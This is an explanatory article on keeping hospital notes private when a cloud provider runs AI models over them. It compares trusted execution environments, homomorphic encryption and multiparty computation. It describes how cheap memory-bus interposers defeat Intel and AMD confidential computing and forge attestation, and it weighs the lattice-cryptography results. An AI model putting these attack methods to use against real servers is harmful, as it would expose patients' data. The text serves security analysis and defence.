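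Both companies' chips are weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware, because of how they encrypt memory. A server's main memory sits on modules outside the processor, and data travels between them over wires called the memory bus. The processor's encryption keeps that data confidential, but encryption alone does not let the processor detect whether someone has altered the stored data (integrity) or whether it is reading the latest version (freshness).

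In simplified form, a server processor encrypts a block of data *P* for the memory address *a* as

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*)

where *K* is a secret key that never leaves the chip. Because the address is part of the calculation, the same data looks different in different places. But nothing in the formula changes with time. Whenever the same data returns to the same address, the same ciphertext returns too, and an observer can notice the repetition. An old ciphertext also remains valid. If somebody puts last minute's *C* back in its place, the processor decrypts it into last minute's data with no sign of an error. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

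Intel's original SGX did provide freshness. The processor kept a counter for each block of memory, raised it at every write and used it in the encryption, so an old ciphertext no longer matched the current count. There were too many counters to store inside the processor, so SGX kept them in main memory and protected them with a second layer of counters, the second layer with a third, and so on up a tree whose top stayed on the chip. Reading one block could require checking several levels of the tree. This was tolerable for a protected region of about 128 megabytes, but a language model with 8 billion weights takes up more than sixty times as much memory, 8 gigabytes, even at one byte per weight. Cloud servers can have terabytes.

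When Intel extended SGX to large servers, it dropped the tree, and neither TDX nor SEV-SNP has one. TechRadar's *Battering down the doors* describes the trade-off as favouring scalability over freshness and integrity. The decision was reasonable, since a TEE can't protect a workload it is too small or too slow to run. The vendors then used access rules to keep attackers away from the ciphertext. Wilke's dissertation on memory encryption explains that SGX and TDX stop hostile software from reading or writing the ciphertext, whereas SEV-SNP only stops it from writing.

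Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that leaked neural networks' weights and users' inputs by watching encrypted memory change. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that prevents the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory. The Hacker News reports that this doesn't stop Mior, because in debug mode the security processor returns the decrypted text.

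These access rules apply to software running on the processor. They do not bind a device attached to the memory bus.

### Four interposers

An interposer is a small board that sits between the processor and a memory module. A passive one reads the traffic, while an active one also changes what the memory receives. Earlier research put the cost of a working set-up at about $170,000, so security planners could treat interposers as tools for well-funded laboratories. In 2025 and 2026, four research projects built working set-ups for $1,000 or less.

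| Attack | Targets | Memory | Cost of equipment | Effect on data | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and altered | Defeated |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Read | Defeated |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secret keys read | Attestation keys extracted |
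| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Read and altered on TDX | Forged on TDX |

Battering RAM and WireTap appeared within days of each other. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* describes the two teams as working independently. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only eavesdropped on memory traffic, while Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was active and could replay old encrypted data. Keysight (2025) stresses that neither attack relied on a software bug or an exotic laboratory. Both worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory, so for a few weeks a cloud provider could have said that its newest servers were unaffected.

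*TEE.fail*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker listening on the memory bus can gradually build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to their contents, at least for data that takes only a few possible values. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. The attack also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding switched on, because that feature hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the bus. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they took attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status".

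Anyone who extracts an attestation key can forge reports as a dishonest vendor could, which does more harm than copying a single document. An attacker could buy a suitable server, rather than break into the one the hospital is using, then extract its key and use it to make an unprotected machine look genuine. Guards and cameras at company B's data centre would not prevent that, although the attacker would still have to get the hospital's traffic to that machine.

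TEE.fail used bulky equipment and needed a slower memory bus, which an alert customer might notice. DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, uses a compact board that runs at the full speed of DDR5. Somebody can install the board in minutes during a single visit, and the rest of the attack is done in software. The attacker also needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which company B has. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it.

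DDRop makes the server's memory lose chosen updates, so the old contents stay in place. The processor accepts them as current because they still decrypt correctly. On TDX, the researchers used this to give their own virtual machine access to any memory address. They then switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and put the original data back. Each attempt to switch on debug mode had a 50% chance of success. The victim kept running, and its attestation still looked normal.

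The researchers also overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, so that the machine passed attestation as a trusted one. As with the forgeries on AMD's chips, the hospital would send notes to hostile software whose attestation had a valid signature.

Both parts of the attack worked in TDX's default mode, which Intel calls logical integrity. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, stops an attacker from tampering with a virtual machine that has a different encryption key, so it would have protected the victim's memory but not prevented the forged measurement. The researchers showed that DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's processors, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX.

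The $159 figure covers the parts for one system in a batch of ten, and excludes assembly and the researchers' months of work. An attacker starting from nothing would have spent far more. But the team has published the design, so later attackers can avoid most of that expense, and even a much higher figure would be small compared with the cost of training a large model.

### What researchers have shown about Nvidia's GPUs

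Of these attacks, TEE.fail affects AI services most directly. It used attestation keys from the main processor to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, running AI workloads outside any TEE while still passing Nvidia's attestation. The GPU relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine, so if the report about the processor is false, a genuine report about the GPU doesn't show that the notes reached it safely.

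None of the four interposer projects broke into an Nvidia GPU itself, either to extract a secret key or to read its memory while it ran in confidential mode. An H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. This makes a comparable attack harder, but a better-equipped attacker might still succeed. Secrecy about the H100's design may also help explain why few attacks have been published, since Gu and colleagues had difficulty working out how the chip is built.

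A later attack on Nvidia hardware does not fill this gap, though it is easy to think it does. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes work at the University of Toronto on Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. The team produced errors on all four workstation cards it tested, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. In July 2025, Nvidia had advised customers to prevent such attacks by switching on error correction, but on an A6000 the new attack bypassed error correction and gave the attacker full control of the host computer.

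The result matters to anyone who shares such a card with strangers, because an attacker only needs to run a program on it. But these cards are from an older generation than the H100 and use a different type of memory, called GDDR6. The experiment also did not test a GPU in confidential mode, so it provides little evidence for or against the protection the hospital would be buying.

### Whether physical attacks count

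The chip makers' main response to interposer attacks is that they never promised to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges TEE.fail and says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to Battering RAM and refers readers to a table in the technical paper that introduced SEV-SNP. Intel and Nvidia also exclude such physical attacks from their products' guarantees. Keysight writes that the threat models for confidential computing "have always excluded physical attacks".

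The vendors have a fair point. Every security product has limits, and AMD published this one in advance, so an attack beyond that limit doesn't show that AMD lied. Full protection against physical attacks might also have made the product too slow to use.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect sensitive data even from the cloud provider. The provider owns the building, racks and servers and employs the people who repair them, so excluding physical access leaves out much of what the provider can do. When KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, it likewise said that the technology does not fully shield data from the provider in practice.

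Both sides describe the technology accurately, but the researchers' description is closer to what a customer would understand from the advertising. A hospital that hears "protected even from company B" is unlikely to assume an exception for when company B opens the server. The exclusion would trouble customers less if vendors stated it next to the promise instead of in a table in a technical paper.

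AMD's practice suggests that the boundary of its threat model is not entirely fixed. In 2024, an attack called BadRAM used altered memory modules to get around SEV-SNP and forge attestation reports. Although the attack required access to the modules, AMD released firmware to counter it, and AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also recommends modules whose identifying data cannot be changed. More recently, academic researchers found a physical attack that might let somebody run their own code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls this attack outside the threat model too, but offers fixes as an extra layer of defence. AMD probably repairs physical weaknesses when it can do so easily in firmware, and otherwise cites the threat model.

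### What a patch can repair

Firmware can block the known attacks on AMD's interconnect. For Fabricked, the security processor can check that the configuration is locked before it sets up the ownership table. Schlüter and colleagues also found a deeper cause. The interconnect can send the security processor's memory requests to a device when the two sets of routing rules overlap. They could not tell whether correcting that behaviour would take a small change or a new generation of processors, since only AMD has the detailed design. Until that behaviour is corrected, AMD depends on blocking each way of exploiting it. According to the overview, the interconnect needs rethinking from the ground up.

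The lack of freshness is a harder problem, because circuits in the processor do the encryption and no firmware update can give them a tree of counters. Firmware could detect BadRAM when the machine started, because the modules contained false information about themselves. Battering RAM's interposer works normally during start-up and starts the attack only later, so the same check misses it. A lasting fix for DDRop and its predecessors needs new silicon, and its designers will face the same speed and memory overhead that led Intel to drop the tree.

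Extracted attestation keys fall somewhere between the two. The vendor can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after learning of the theft, and an attacker who copies a key from their own server has no reason to disclose it. In the meantime, a hospital on Intel hardware can ask company B to use TDX's cryptographic integrity mode, which would prevent DDRop from reading the memory of the hospital's virtual machine. The hospital would have to confirm the setting through attestation, and DDRop can still forge the launch measurement in that mode.

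## Homomorphic encryption and the hardness of lattice problems

With homomorphic encryption, company B's machines never hold the key to the hospital's notes, so even a malicious hypervisor or a device on the memory bus would get only ciphertext. The secrecy of the notes depends instead on a lattice problem being hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of that problem whose running time grows much more slowly, as the problem gets larger, than cryptographers had expected.

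### Learning with errors

The problem is learning with errors, or LWE. Take a secret list *s* of *n* whole numbers and a modulus *q* at which all arithmetic wraps around. Then produce many pairs (*a*, *b*) with

*b* = ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ + *e* mod *q*

where *a* is a random list of *n* numbers, ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and *e* is a small random error, different for each pair. The task, as Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, state it, is to find *s* from the pairs when the errors are much smaller than *q*. Without the errors, anyone could treat the pairs as simultaneous equations and solve them by elimination. With the errors, elimination fails, because combining equations also combines their errors, which soon drown out the answer.

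Without errors, the lists of *b* values that different keys produce would form a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. The errors push the real list slightly off the grid, and finding the key means finding the nearest grid point. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a practical way to do it in many hundreds.

To encrypt a number, the hospital adds it to *b* after multiplying it by a scale that makes it much larger than the error. Suppose the key is the single number 7, the modulus is 1,000 and the scale is 100. To encrypt 2, the hospital picks 120 at random for *a* and 3 for the error:

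120 × 7 + 100 × 2 + 3 = 1,043, which wraps around to 43

The ciphertext is (120, 43). To encrypt 3, the hospital picks 55 and an error of −2, which gives (55, 683). Company B adds the two ciphertexts, entry by entry, and returns (175, 726). The hospital then uses its key to decrypt the sum:

726 − 175 × 7 = −499, which wraps around to 501

The nearest multiple of 100 is 500, so the answer is 5. Company B has added 2 and 3 without learning either number. The company could break this toy scheme by trying all 1,000 possible keys, but a real scheme has far too many keys to try.

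### Noise and bootstrapping

The 1 left over in 501 is the sum of the two errors. Errors, which cryptographers also call noise, grow with every operation. If company B multiplies the first ciphertext by a model weight of 4, it gets (480, 172), which decrypts to 812. The answer is 8, but the error has grown from 3 to 12. Once an error passes 50, the hospital rounds to the wrong number.

Multiplying two ciphertexts also uses up part of the modulus. Suppose the hospital had encrypted 2 and 3 with the same random choices but a modulus of 100,000. The ciphertexts would hide the values 203 and 298, whose product is 60,494. This represents 6 at a scale of 10,000. Company B would bring the scale back to 100 by dividing the ciphertext by 100, which would leave about 605 (600, representing 6, plus an error of 5). But the division would also shrink the modulus from 100,000 to 1,000, which is too small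 for another such multiplication. Each multiplication uses up one "level" of the modulus, so a ciphertext can undergo only a limited number in a row.

Bootstrapping restores the levels. Company B first treats the ciphertext as if its modulus had always been much larger. With a larger modulus, (175, 726) decrypts to −499 rather than 501. The result is off by a multiple of the old modulus, 1,000, which company B has to remove without decrypting. According to *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues, 2026), most implementations do this with a polynomial that approximates a sine wave. A wave that repeats every 1,000 has the same height at −499 as at 501, so applying it removes the unwanted multiple.

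Evaluating that polynomial takes many multiplications, so a bootstrap uses up some of the levels it restores. AR-HE, the system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, has 13 usable levels after each bootstrap. One bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an H100, around a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

### Rings and the CKKS scheme

Plain LWE is inefficient because hiding one number takes a whole list of random ones. The ring version, Ring-LWE, replaces the lists with polynomials that have *n* coefficients, where *n* is a power of two. Whenever a multiplication produces *X*ⁿ, it is replaced with −1. If *n* is 4, for example, *X*³ × *X*² gives *X*⁵, which is *X*⁴ × *X* and so becomes −*X*. Multiplying a random polynomial by the secret one mixes every coefficient of the key into every coefficient of the result, so a single pair of polynomials can hide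 thousands of numbers at once. But the polynomials also give Ring-LWE a regular structure that plain LWE doesn't have and that an attacker might exploit.

Most recent systems for encrypted language models use a Ring-LWE scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. A CKKS ciphertext with polynomials of degree 65,536 can hold up to 32,768 numbers, each in its own slot. CKKS treats the encryption error as a rounding error. For example, if 5 is scaled up to 500 and the error changes it to 501, CKKS reads the result as 5.01 instead of rounding it to 5. Neural networks usually tolerate such small inaccuracies.

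The server can add ciphertexts slot by slot, multiply them slot by slot, and rotate the numbers from one slot to another. These operations are enough for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model, but not for all of it. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1, uses exponentials and a division:

weight of score *i* = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) + …)

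Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer to a similar size, divides by a square root. Designers have to replace this operation and the exponential function, exp(*x*), with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. The polynomial 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 approximates exp(*x*) well when *x* is 1 (2.67 instead of 2.72) but badly when *x* is 5 (39 instead of 148). A polynomial with more terms works over a wider range but uses up more levels and needs more bootstraps. The designer also has to predict the range, because the server can't read the encrypted numbers to check whether any fall outside it.

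The approximations can be very accurate. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the prompt stage of Llama-3-8B under encryption, and the decrypted result differed from the correct one by about 0.035%. Small differences can still change which token (a word or part of a word) is chosen when two candidates have nearly equal scores. In the AR-HE tests, on much smaller models, the encrypted model chose a different token from the ordinary model at some steps.

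Applying such a function during the bootstrap can save time. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues refreshed 32,768 numbers in 6.1 milliseconds on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. Refreshing them and applying GELU, a function found in many language models, together took 7.4 milliseconds. However, the results were accurate to only about seven binary digits and had only one level left.

### What the hospital has to believe

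The hospital has to believe that nobody can solve Ring-LWE at the sizes its software uses. The sizes matter because a larger modulus makes the problem easier if the errors stay small. Homomorphic encryption needs a huge modulus to provide enough levels. You et al. tested bootstrapping with a modulus of up to 1,747 bits. Designers compensate for the large modulus by using polynomials of very high degree.

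Every system that bootstraps also depends on a less familiar assumption, called circular security. To multiply and bootstrap ciphertexts, the server needs evaluation keys, which the hospital makes from its secret key and sends with the data. For bootstrapping, these include an encryption of the secret key under itself. Circular security is the assumption that publishing this encryption is safe. It doesn't follow from the hardness of LWE, but no attack on it is known in the schemes now in use.

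The secret key has to stay with the hospital. The encryption does not protect the data if an intruder copies the key from the hospital's computers, or if the encryption software, which company A might have supplied, secretly sends the key out.

A subtler danger is specific to approximate schemes such as CKKS. In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that a decrypted result can reveal the key. In the toy example, company B already has the ciphertext (175, 726). If the hospital tells it that the exact decrypted value was 501, company B can write

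175 × key = 726 − 501 = 225 mod 1,000

This equation has no error, and only 25 of the 1,000 possible keys satisfy it. In Ring-LWE, one such equation can be enough to recover the whole key. A hospital could reveal such an equation by attaching raw decrypted numbers to a bug report. Sharing the finished summary is much safer, because turning numbers into words discards the last digits, where the error is. AR-HE rules out the attack by assuming that the hospital never returns a decrypted result to the server.

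Finally, basic HE doesn't check the result, so the hospital has to trust that company B computed the right function. If company B adds 100 to the second number in (175, 726), the hospital decrypts 6 instead of 5. A malicious server could also send back damaged ciphertexts and learn something about the key from whether the hospital complains. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) assumes a semi-honest server, as AR-HE's design does, which rules out both behaviors.

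In return, the hospital gets better protection against side channels than most TEEs offer. In AR-HE, the order of operations and the memory addresses depend only on public facts, such as the length of the prompt. Company B can therefore time every step and watch every memory access without learning anything about the patient.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, for problems on module lattices. Module lattices are built from one or more polynomial components. The rank, *k*, is the number of components, and each component has degree *n*. Ring-LWE keys consist of a single polynomial, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist quantum computers, use several small polynomials.

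CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time as roughly

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, the time is quasi-polynomial in *n*, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring constants, when *n* is 65,536 the quasi-polynomial *n*^(log₂ *n*) is 2^256, whereas the exponential 2ⁿ has nearly 20,000 decimal digits.

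However, the attack's constants are enormous. CIRG used AI models to optimise it and estimated that breaking the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks on those standards need far fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind behind plain LWE. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

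Experts agree that nobody can use the attack today. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that it would take longer to run than the life of the galaxy. Experts differ more about its implications. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and pointed out that constants often improve. After reading the full paper, Aaronson added that the amount of computation is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the practical effect may depend strongly on whether somebody can improve that part (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards any easier to break.

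In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that seemed to solve LWE in polynomial time for certain parameters. Smart noted in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that fully homomorphic encryption is among the techniques that rely on LWE. Nine days later, Chen announced a bug with no known fix, according to *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* (2024). The Record reported in December 2026 that the proofs for Anthropic's later result are machine-checked, so a similar error is unlikely.

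### Consequences for homomorphic encryption

CIRG's assessment concerns the US standards and doesn't mention homomorphic encryption, whose parameters are very different.

Anthropic's result does not change security against ordinary computers. AR-HE's parameters aim for 128 bits of classical security, meaning that the best attack on such a computer should take about 2^128 operations.

Homomorphic encryption is more exposed to quantum computers than the standards are. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says the standards are safe for now because the new attack needs polynomials of extremely large degree, and theirs have degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. Systems for encrypted language models use a degree of 65,536. Rank also gives the standards some protection, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing the rank while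 keeping the degree at 256. Ring-LWE instead keeps the rank as low as possible and increases the degree, which is the change that most favors the new attack over older ones.

That doesn't make an attack practical. CIRG's formula allows a rough calculation, not a proper estimate. At a fixed rank, the attack takes about 2^(*c* × (log₂ *n*)²) operations, where *c* depends on the rank. For the smallest version of ML-KEM, (log₂ *n*)² is 64 and the attack takes more than 2^1,000 operations, so *c* is more than 15. For a degree of 65,536, (log₂ *n*)² is 256, so with the same *c* the attack would take more than 2^3,800 operations. The lower rank of Ring-LWE makes *c* smaller by an unknown amount, but *c* would have to fall about thirtyfold, to about one half, for the attack to take only 2^128 operations. The calculation also ignores the modulus and the size of the errors, which Ryan says have a large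 effect and which are very different in homomorphic encryption.

The result matters more for how designers could respond to a better attack. Until now, they could double the degree of the polynomials, which roughly doubles the number of bits of security if the modulus stays the same. Under the new formula, doubling the degree *n* from 65,536 to 131,072 raises (log₂ *n*)² by only 13%, from 256 to 289. Designers would instead have to raise the rank or give up the ring structure. Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on plain LWE, which for ordinary encryption mainly means larger keys. Homomorphic encryption would suffer much more, because it would lose the compact packing of thousands of numbers that makes current speeds possible.

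CIRG's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations doesn't help much either. Two layers of encryption can protect a message in transit, but a server can't compute on the data if the outer layer isn't homomorphic, and all the practical fully homomorphic schemes rely on the hardness of lattice problems.

The quantum result matters more to the hospital the longer its notes need to stay secret. Company B could store the ciphertexts now and decrypt them decades later, if quantum computers and the attack both improve enough. A patient's psychiatric history could still be sensitive then. The result is a minor concern for data that loses its value within a few years.

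Other evidence also suggests that structure is the weak point. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that a well-known proof of Ring-LWE's hardness no longer gives good reason to trust it. The proof shows that anyone who can break Ring-LWE can also solve certain problems on ideal lattices, which are structured too. This was reassuring while those problems looked hard, but the blog argues that no expert would now rely on their hardness. If they turned out to be easy, Ring-LWE would not necessarily be broken, but there would be one less reason to believe it is secure.

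In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that also uses structured lattices. Anthropic estimated that attacking one version, HAWK-512, would take 2^108 basic operations, down from 2^150. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the AI model took about 60 hours to develop and check the attack, which doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general. Homomorphic encryption is therefore safe from HAWK's flaw. But the estimate for HAWK-512 fell by a factor of about four trillion after those 60 hours of work, which is a reason to choose homomorphic encryption parameters with a large security margin.

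The one new classical attack has no practical effect. In October 2026, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with much prompting from Smart, applies the method behind the refutation to Ring-LWE with keys made of zeros and ones. In theory, the attack's running time grows more slowly than an exponential. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, more than any computer could store.

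### How fast it runs

In November 2026, You and colleagues published some of the fastest results for a language model of useful size. Their system, TurboFHE, automatically divides encrypted computations among several GPUs. They used it for the prefill stage of Llama-3-8B, with a prompt of 128 private tokens, or about a hundred English words. They also give figures for two earlier systems, Sylph (by Park and colleagues) and Cerium.

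| System | Task | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 94.5 s (H100) | 25.3 s (H100) |
| TurboFHE | Same | 85.3 s (RTX PRO 6000) | 21.6 s (RTX PRO 6000) |
| Sylph | Same | 116 s (RTX PRO 6000) | 20 s (RTX PRO 6000) |
| Cerium | One of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B | 10.6 s (H100) | 1.9 s (H100) |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B, each generated token | Under 100 s | Not given |
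| AR-HE | GPT-2 small, prompt | 4,630 s (H100) | Not given |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small, each generated token | 544 s (H100) | Not given |

An ordinary GPU handles such a prompt in well under a second. The H100, a much more expensive data-centre GPU, is slower here than the RTX PRO 6000, perhaps because homomorphic encryption works with whole numbers. The RTX PRO 6000 can do 120 trillion whole-number operations per second and the H100 only 33.5 trillion, according to You and colleagues.

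Cerium's figures come from a different encrypted version of the model, whose 32 layers would take more than five minutes on one H100 if they all took equally long. When both ran the same version, TurboFHE was about as fast as Cerium on one H100 and about 10% faster on eight.

For the full prompt, eight GPUs ran less than four times as fast as one, partly because softmax and normalisation need chains of bootstraps that must run one after another.

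After prefill, the model needs another pass through all its layers for each further token it writes. Ordinary systems speed this up by caching intermediate results for the earlier tokens, but the cache grows with every token, which doesn't suit the fixed layouts of homomorphic ciphertexts. Yu and colleagues designed Cachemir to handle a growing cache under encryption. Even so, at close to 100 seconds per token, a 130-token summary would take about three and a half hours.

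In most such systems, the hospital's computer also has to stay online. After each pass, the server sends back encrypted scores for every possible next token. The hospital decrypts them, picks a token, and sends it back encrypted. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, the hospital would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens. AR-HE avoids these exchanges by choosing the token under encryption, so the hospital can send its prompt and disconnect. By its designers' formula, bootstrapping for Llama-3-8B would take about 26 minutes per token, with only 32 tokens of context.

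There is room to make this faster. AR-HE needs 1,072 bootstraps for each token GPT-2 small generates, and these take nearly three quarters of the 544 seconds. TurboFHE performs a bootstrap in 18.8 milliseconds on an H100, about a twentieth of AR-HE's time, though the two use different settings. TurboFHE also runs BERT-Base, a small model that analyses text but doesn't write it, in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU. THOR, a 2025 system whose method TurboFHE uses, took 602 seconds.

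Agulló-Domingo and colleagues reached a bootstrapping time of 4.82 milliseconds, but at low precision and with only one level left. Cerium takes 14.5 milliseconds on one Nvidia B200 GPU and leaves 18 levels. Simulations of specialised chips suggest times of around one millisecond, but nobody sells such a chip yet.

### Where companies already use it

Companies already use homomorphic encryption for much smaller jobs. Since 2024, Apple has used it in a photo feature that recognises landmarks and in Live Caller ID Lookup, which lets an iPhone look up an unknown number on a server without revealing the number to that server. Microsoft's Edge browser uses it to check saved passwords against lists of stolen ones.

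Lookups suit homomorphic encryption because they need very few multiplications in a row. In the simplest version, the phone encrypts a list with a 1 in the position of the entry it needs and a 0 everywhere else. The server multiplies each entry in its table by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. The other entries are multiplied by 0, so the encrypted sum equals the chosen entry. This takes one round of multiplication and no bootstrapping. For requests that need a large language model, Apple uses Private Cloud Compute, which relies on hardware Apple designed.

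## Secure multiparty computation and the promise not to collude

Homomorphic encryption is slow because one server has to do all the work on ciphertexts. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) avoids much of that work by splitting the hospital's notes into shares and having several servers do ordinary arithmetic on them. It protects the notes only if the servers' operators don't collude.

### One private multiplication

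Suppose the hospital's input is 7, company A's weight is 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. The hospital splits 7 into two shares, 613 for the first server and 394 for the second, which add up to 1,007 and wrap around to 7. Company A splits 5 into 208 and 797.

To add the hidden numbers, each server adds its own two shares. The first gets 821 and the second gets 191, which together make 1,012, or 12 after wrapping around. The servers don't need to send each other anything to do this, so addition adds almost no overhead.

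Multiplication is harder, because the full product includes terms such as 613 × 797, and no server has both numbers. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers and their product. Somebody prepares it before the hospital's data arrives and gives each server a share of all three numbers. Suppose the triple is (3, 4, 12). Each server subtracts its share of 3 from its share of the input, and its share of 4 from its share of the weight. The servers then exchange the results and add them up. This gives both servers the input minus 3, which is 4, and the weight minus 4, which is 1.

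Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, give the formula for the last step. If the triple is (*a*, *b*, *c*) and the opened differences are α and β, the product is

*c* + α*b* + β*a* + αβ = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35

Each server applies this formula to its own shares of the triple, and one of them adds the 4 at the end. The first server gets 468 and the second gets 567. These add up to 1,035, which wraps around to 35. Neither server has seen the 7, the 5 or the 35.

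The opened difference of 4 reveals nothing about the input, because the 3 was random. A random number of 5 was just as likely, and with an input of 9 it would have produced the same difference. But each triple is safe to use only once. If the servers used the same 3 to hide a second input of 9, they would open a difference of 6 and learn that the second input was 2 larger than the first.

When the weights are public, each server can multiply its share by the weight without using a triple or sending a message. Open-weight models therefore need fewer triples and messages. Their attention layers still need triples because they multiply hidden numbers together.

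### Why the network sets the pace

Non-linear functions need many more messages. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) approximates the GELU function in four pieces: zero below −4, the input itself above 3, and a polynomial for each of two ranges in between. The servers must not learn which range the input falls into, so they cannot compute only the relevant piece, as an ordinary program would. Instead, they evaluate both polynomials and select the right result using several comparisons whose yes-or-no answers stay hidden. Softmax also requires finding the largest of many hidden scores and dividing by a hidden total.

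The servers can bundle thousands of independent multiplications into one message, but any step that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. Running a language model involves a long chain of such steps. Ma and colleagues estimated how their two-server system, FuseFSS, would perform on slower networks, and their figures imply about 1,116 rounds of messages for BERT-base to process a single 128-token input. On a connection that carries 400 megabytes per second with a round trip of 4 milliseconds, this would take 9.94 seconds. About one second of that is computation, and the rest is split almost equally between transmitting data and waiting for replies.

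A four-millisecond round trip is typical of data centres in the same region. Between Europe and the eastern United States, a round trip takes about 80 milliseconds, so 1,116 rounds would add about 90 seconds of waiting. The servers run fastest when they are close together, but a hospital worried about collusion may want them in different countries.

### How many servers have to be honest

MPC protocols differ in how many dishonest servers they tolerate and how badly those servers may behave. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey with experiments on 25 protocols, sorts them by these two properties.

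| Arrangement | What the hospital has to believe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two semi-honest servers | Both follow the protocol and do not pool their shares | Triples, and messages for each multiplication of hidden numbers |
| Three semi-honest servers, honest majority | All follow the protocol and no two pool their shares | A third operator, though multiplication is cheaper |
| Three servers, one of them possibly malicious | At least two are honest | Extra checks on the computation |
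| Any number, all but one possibly malicious | At least one is honest | Usually the most traffic, and any server can halt the work |

Adding a third server does not necessarily make collusion harder. *PUMA* splits each number into three shares and gives each server two of them. This speeds up the computation because the servers can multiply without triples, but it also lets any two servers reconstruct everything. Secrecy is weaker as a result, because three pairs of servers could collude against the hospital, compared with one pair in a two-server system.

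The hospital gets more protection from a protocol that stays secure when all but one of the servers are malicious. Popa calls this the natural threat model when the data owners run the protocol themselves, since each owner has to trust only itself. Such protocols require a lot of computation and communication, so designers often assume an honest majority or use two outside servers instead.

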